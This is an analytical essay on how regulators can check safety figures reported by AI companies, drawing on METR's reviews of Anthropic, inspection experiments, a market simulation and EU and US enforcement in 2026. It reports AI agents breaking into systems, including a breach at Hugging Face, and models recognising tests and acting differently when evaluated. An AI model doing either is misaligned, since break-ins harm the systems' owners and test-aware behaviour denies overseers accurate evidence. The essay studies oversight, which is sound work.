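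Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since the details that matter most for judging a model's risk are often useful to competitors too. But a company that decides what counts as secret can also hide findings that are merely embarrassing, so the right to dispute a redaction publicly is valuable.

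Nobody assigns evaluators to AI developers at random. A government could do this by collecting a fee from every developer and paying randomly assigned evaluators from the pool. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations can do the work, and with only three evaluators, for example, the assignments would still be fairly predictable. Some evaluators might also have staff who used to work for the company they were assigned.

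Back-checks, which repeat an auditor's measurements, are harder to use for AI than for pollution. Engineers can remeasure the smoke from a chimney two weeks later to see whether the auditor told the truth, and they could do something similar with an AI model's test score. But an evaluator's most important finding is often a judgement, such as that the risk of catastrophe is low, and a second measurement can't settle whether that judgement was right.

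### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in its August report that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. On 20 October, METR published its assessment of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to their training or the company's safeguards. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

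An official who recorded only that the company and the outside reviewer both rated the risk "low" would miss nearly everything useful in the review. If the models are safe because of good training and safeguards, the next model may be safe for the same reasons. If they are safe because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, the rating becomes less reliable with each new model, and no one can know in advance when it will stop being true.

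The review also shows how much a reviewer's findings depend on access. METR wrote it under older terms, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic didn't remove anything, and METR says the process changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without them, a reader of the public report would have had too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true.

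METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, drew on much more information than its first, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, in this case from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the better access may not explain why the second one disputed a threshold. Still, a regulator would want an outsider to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

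Being open to outsiders can also improve a company's own figures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search that found three break-ins by Claude models had missed a set of records. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might have found the gap eventually, but METR's request led staff to look again. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

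### The costs of checking

**Random sampling.** A regulator that rechecks 20% of a company's figures at random will miss any single false one four times out of five. If the company falsifies ten, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%

The penalty for a single false figure has to be more than five times what the company gains from it, or the company still profits on average by cheating. The regulator should also choose the sample itself, rather than leave that choice to the company as the EU's code does.

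Random sampling is a good way to check a reported rate but a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic's four incidents had each filled one record out of 481 million, a random sample of 10,000 records would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. Finding them took a targeted search, and the first such search failed because the list of records was incomplete. A random sample from that list would also have left out the missing records.

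Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises measuring how often a model rejects both harmful and harmless requests. A developer then can't improve one figure by making the other much worse without anyone noticing.

Tracking more metrics takes more work. Chan and colleagues propose several for tracking oversight of AI research, and the most laborious involves going back through finished work to find errors that human reviewers missed. More metrics also produce more false alarms. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A regulator that investigates every alarm will waste a lot of time, but one that waits for several alarms at once gives a company room to game a few of the indicators.

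**Unannounced tests.** The EPA could have stopped cities from planning around its calendar by measuring every day, but that cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule would have added $12 million a year to the network's $48 million annual cost. Random dates would have needed no more measurements, but the agency thought they would be too much trouble to administer.

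An AI regulator could quite cheaply test the product that the public gets, without warning the company, by opening ordinary customer accounts. This would catch a company that had given evaluators a better-behaved version. The regulator would still need the company's cooperation to test unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. The model may also recognise an artificial task, even when the company doesn't know about the test.

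More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they can be dangerous. A test that gives a model real internet access and weak safeguards is realistic partly because the model can do real damage. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its tests involving internet access after its own incidents. This made its testing safer, but probably also easier for a model to recognise.

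**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know that a figure is misleading when outsiders have no reason to suspect it. In October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, resigned and said publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Robinson's view that the problem is cultural and goes deeper than particular rules. Robinson knew how the reports were put together, but his warning doesn't identify a false figure that a regulator could correct.

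Regulators can't choose when whistleblowers come forward, and those who do may know only part of what happened or have a grudge. They also take a large personal risk. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Legal protection and a confidential channel to the regulator cost little compared with a billion-dollar evaluation programme. These measures are most useful if the regulator can demand the records that the employee says exist.

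## When reported figures change a regulator's decision

A regulator can have an accurate figure and not act on it. Somebody has to receive the figure, understand it and act on it, and each of these steps has failed in the past. NHTSA didn't learn at first that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, because Cruise left this out of its reports. NRC inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw boric acid on the reactor's lid but didn't realise what it could mean. Other NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then agreed to let it run for longer.

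A reported figure matters to a regulator's decision only if a different figure would have led to a different decision. If officials would have allowed a model's release whether it scored 20% or 80%, the score made no difference. Even if officials quote a figure, it may not have influenced them, because officials who have already made up their minds can usually find one to quote.

### Six conditions

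A figure seems most likely to pass that test when:

1. A rule links it to a response, so officials who do nothing have to explain why.
2. The regulator has the legal power to respond.
3. Its staff can interpret the figure and notice what is missing.
4. The figure arrives before the decision.
5. Officials trust the figure enough to defend a decision based on it.
6. Politicians support the regulator when a powerful company objects.

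The NRC's Action Matrix is a good example of the first condition, but AI companies' statements about pausing are not. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of them has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so no test result could oblige them to stop.

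Companies also need someone with the power to act. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. A safety team without that power may understand a bad result and still be unable to stop the launch.

### What officials do with performance data

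Researchers in public administration have long studied whether officials use the data they receive. Moynihan and Pandey proposed in 2010 that the field treat this as a "big question", according to *Does Managerial Use of Performance Information Matter to Organizational Outcomes?*, a later study of school principals. Moynihan, in *Measuring and Encouraging Performance Information Use in Government*, describes four kinds of use:

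- Purposeful: officials use the data to run a programme better, for example by moving money to where the problems are.
- Passive: they collect and publish the data because they have to.
- Political: they choose and interpret figures to make themselves look good.
- Perverse: they improve the figures in ways that work against the programme's goals, which is gaming.

Surveys are a popular way to find out which of these is happening. GAO, the audit office that investigated Davis-Besse, surveyed US federal employees seven times between 1997 and 2020, asking how much they used performance data in activities such as setting priorities, allocating resources and correcting problems. The answers range from "to no extent" to "to a very great extent". Moynihan counts two of the activities, refining the measures and revising the goals, as passive use. That seems harsh, but AI regulators should take it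 as a warning, because they could easily spend years improving their metrics and templates without using any of them to make a decision.

These surveys have a weakness, which is that people describe their own behaviour. An official knows which answer sounds better, and may not remember whether the figure or the hunch came first. Moynihan still considers surveys the most practical way to track use across a government, but suggests adding other methods. A government can count how often officials download the data, although this gives little weight to a senior official who looks once and then reorganises a department. Interviews can show how senior people reach their decisions. In experiments, researchers give decision-makers different figures, or none, and compare their decisions. This comes closest to the stricter test, but the decisions are usually hypothetical.

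Researchers have repeatedly found that purposeful use increases with a mature measurement system, stakeholder involvement, support from leaders, enough capacity to handle the data, a culture that welcomes innovation, and clear goals. Several of these match the conditions above. Legal power isn't among them, perhaps because managers who run a public programme already have authority over it. But a regulator has to use data about somebody else's product, and the owner can object.

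In one experiment, school principals were more likely to download performance data when they had more authority over hiring and when the data compared their school with others. This suggests that people are more willing to look at figures they can act on. If so, giving AI regulators more power could also make them more attentive to the reports they already get.

It is harder to show that using data improves results. The later study of principals found higher scores on high-stakes tests at schools whose principals used data for strategic planning, but good principals may both use data and raise scores in other ways. Moynihan calls the evidence that performance management systems improve government performance "remarkably thin".

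The same figure can also influence one decision-maker and not another. Under President George W. Bush, the White House scored federal programmes, and the scores clearly affected the budgets it requested for them. It is less clear that Congress followed those requests. Elected officials are generally reluctant to let data change their views, and Moynihan reports that policymakers resist attempts to correct this bias more than the public does. They also pay more attention to bad results than to good ones. Politicians will probably pay attention to an alarming test result for an AI model, but those who think the danger is exaggerated may still dismiss it.

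### An experiment with inspections

If a regulator doesn't trust its data, it can send more inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with an Indian environmental regulator in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. When it can choose freely, the regulator concentrates on the plants it suspects. Half of all plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. The researchers used the experiment to model these choices, and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

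The regulator managed this even though its information about pollution was poor. Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plants are very dirty, and that an inspection cuts pollution by 20 tonnes at a very dirty plant and by 1 tonne at any other. Fifty random inspections would reach about five of the very dirty plants:

5 × 20 + 45 × 1 = 145 tonnes

If the regulator's suspicions are good enough to send 20 of the 50 inspections to very dirty plants, it gets:

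20 × 20 + 30 × 1 = 430 tonnes

The regulator does three times as well, but most of its inspections still go to the wrong plants. Better information would help it further, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The threefold difference comes from the model rather than from a direct comparison of two groups of plants. An AI regulator also has only a few companies to watch, so it would mostly choose which models, claims or logs to examine. It has far less experience to guide its suspicions than a regulator that visits some plants ten times a year.

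### Fixed rules and judgement

The Indian experiment is good evidence for letting officials decide where to look, but much weaker evidence for letting them decide how to respond once they find a serious problem. A rule on shutdowns would have made the NRC's compromise over Davis-Besse harder to reach, or at least harder to explain.

I think officials should use judgement to choose what to inspect, and a rule to set the minimum response to a clear result. They should be free to respond more strongly than the rule requires, because no rule covers every danger, but they should publish their reasons if they respond more weakly. A published rule also makes it harder for a company to accuse officials of singling it out.

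A regulator should also keep some random inspections. Suspicions can be wrong in the same way for years, and a company that the regulator trusts may get too few visits to prove it wrong, as Davis-Besse did. In the example above, suppose that ten of the 50 inspections are random and the regulator chooses the other 40 as well as before:

0.2 × 145 + 0.8 × 430 = 373 tonnes

That is 13% less than if it chose them all. The reduction seems worth accepting to find out, over several years, how good its suspicions are.

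### A simulated market with a regulator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market, because nobody can rerun the real one with different rules. The simulation has six AI companies, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In the main version, language models decide for the companies, funders and regulator, and fixed rules determine the rest. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month.

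The simulated regulator has roughly the information a real one gets from public sources: benchmark scores, market shares, headlines, company announcements and the number of incidents at each company over the past ten months. It doesn't see how capable the models really are, how satisfied customers are, or how much each company spends on safety. It can ask for voluntary pledges, publish a warning, require disclosure, order an audit, impose a penalty or open an emergency investigation. An audit slows a company's research for three months but can't keep a model off the market.

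In one run, the leading company had a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. This is only one run, but it shows that customers can punish a company long before a regulator with no fixed rule acts.

Incident counts can also mislead the simulated regulator if it doesn't account for market share. Under the simulation's rules, a company with 60% of the market has about three times as many incidents as an equally careful company with 5%, but the smaller company has almost four times as many per customer.

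Removing the regulator had no consistent effect on how concentrated the market became. Removing all incidents consistently made it more concentrated, with the leading company ending with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in the matching runs. The comparison measured market shares, not safety, so it doesn't show that only incidents discipline companies. The simulation was also a weak test of the regulator, because the simulated companies get no direct news of its actions and notice only the effects on themselves, so a penalty for one company can hardly deter the others.

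The main experiment varied whether benchmarks were public or secret. Secrecy is meant to stop companies from preparing for a particular test. When all 13 benchmarks became secret, the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on ten but grew on three: following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap grew because the secret questions tested a slightly different mixture of abilities. Suppose that a clinical test is supposed to be 80% medical knowledge and 20% reasoning, and that a model scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning:

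0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54

If the secret questions turn out to be only 60% knowledge, the score is:

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58

The model's score rises four points without any gain in its medical knowledge. A regulator that uses secret tests should therefore have an outside expert check that the questions still measure what they are supposed to.

Dave and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. They assigned each benchmark its mixture of abilities by hand, and which benchmarks got worse depends on those choices. The simulation has a single jurisdiction and leaves out companies' internal safety tests, which matter a great deal in real release decisions. They also assumed that a penalty cuts a company's chance of an incident by a quarter for as long as the penalty lasts, so the simulation can't show whether penalties work. They suggest using it to study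 disclosure rules and audits next, which would be more useful to regulators than the results so far.

### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission and its AI Office have had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine companies, TNW reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

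The office also needs people to use these powers. Suppose that the office receives 40 updated Model Reports a year, and that it takes four people three weeks to check one properly:

40 × 4 × 3 = 480 weeks of work

At 44 working weeks a year, that is full-time work for 11 people. The experts behind the code's safety chapter wanted 100 safety staff, who could manage it easily. A unit of 20 would spend more than half its time on routine reading, before it tested a model or opened an investigation.

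Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month. These would be the first such investigations. Both companies have disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face.

Reported metrics seem to have played little part in the Commission's plans. The companies' disclosures clearly mattered, but they described incidents, and no threshold or test score appears to have prompted the plans. If OpenAI had reported half the rate of misbehaviour in its Model Report, the Commission would probably still want to investigate a break-in at another company. Model Reports are confidential, though, so they may have influenced officials in ways that outsiders can't see. They could also matter later as evidence of what the companies knew about the risks.

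The Commission has been slow by the industry's standards. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four and a half months before Bloomberg's report. OpenAI has since released Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the investigators' findings may describe models that few people still use. Investigators can still examine how the company contains its tests, which probably changes more slowly than its models.

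### The American order of June 2026

The US government acted much faster. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order cited national security and that one of the models, Fable 5, had been available to the public for only a few days. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

Published figures gave officials reason to worry. An earlier Anthropic system, Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. But Fable 5 was a successor with added safeguards, so officials couldn't tell from the Mythos figures alone how dangerous it was to release. They would also have needed to know how well the safeguards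 worked.

Outsiders can't tell whether a better result on some test would have prevented the order, or what persuaded officials to let the models return. Alarm about what such models can do surely contributed, but that is different from a particular figure changing the decision.

| | EU AI Office | June order |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule linking a figure to a response** | No, companies set their own tiers | None published |
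| **Legal power** | Strong since August, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers research and testing | Export controls |
| **Skilled staff** | Well regarded, but few | Available in government, but their role is unclear |
| **Figures before the decision** | Companies can submit reports on release day or later | Unclear; the order came after release |
| **Trust in the figures** | Depends largely on companies' own tests | Unknown |
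| **Political support** | Untested against a large penalty | Strong |

The American government had enough legal power and political support to act within days. Speed is valuable if a model is dangerous. But a company that doesn't know which result led to an order can't easily fix the problem or show that officials made a mistake. Other companies can learn only that they should stay on good terms with the government. A published rule would have let people check whether the decision was right.

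### Pressure from published figures

A published figure can also change a company's behaviour without any action by a regulator, if customers, investors or employees respond to it. Moynihan thinks the public rarely uses data on government performance, except mainly for services that people can choose between or that matter to them personally, such as schools and doctors.

People can respond strongly when a safer alternative is available. In 2007, researchers published an analysis of the cardiovascular risks of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, and American regulators added a prominent warning to the drug. Dave and colleagues calculated the drug's share of prescriptions within its class for patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Over the next three years or so, that share averaged 19% in the Northeast, down from 56%, and 23% in the Midwest,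 down from 49%. Use of a similar drug rose. The analysis and the warning came in the same year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

Companies can also suffer for what their rivals do. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal, the damage to other German carmakers' reputations reduced their annual American sales by an estimated 34.6%. They also gained customers who left Volkswagen, which brought the net decline to 23.5%. AI companies may therefore have a selfish reason to care about their competitors' safety.

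These cases are less encouraging for catastrophic risks from AI. A patient who switches drugs avoids the danger, but a customer who switches chatbots is just as exposed to an attack that someone else carries out with the old one. Customers have a better reason to respond to figures about privacy or bad medical advice. Pressure over catastrophic risks would probably have to come from employees, investors and voters.

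The AI Safety Index is the most prominent attempt to create such pressure with public grades. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators:

| Company | Previous grade | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
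| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The letters are easy to understand, but they exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If each expert graded every area and all the grades counted equally, there were 42 grades for OpenAI. Raising three of them by one step, such as from a C to a C+, would have added:

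3 × 0.3 / 42 ≈ 0.02

That would probably have kept OpenAI at a C+, so its drop to a C is weak evidence that the company became less safe. The index also added two indicators this time, on major safety incidents and military use, so some changes may reflect the new indicators rather than new behaviour. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

Some indicators are only loosely related to safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025. A company could do both quickly without making its models any safer. Doing so might raise its grade very little, because the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. But a regulator using the grades should still look at the evidence behind them.

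There is little sign so far that the grades have made companies safer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines in the EU and the United States were also approaching. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. They did this even though they could expect reviewers to notice, since the institute now publishes the index twice a year. Without the index they might have retreated further, but competition seems to have mattered more to them than a bad grade.

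The index may be more useful for helping regulators decide which companies to examine. Its reviewers want Mistral, the French company in last place, to publish a full safety framework, but a bad grade can't force it to. If Mistral's models are powerful enough to fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk, the AI Office can require the company to explain how it manages that risk.
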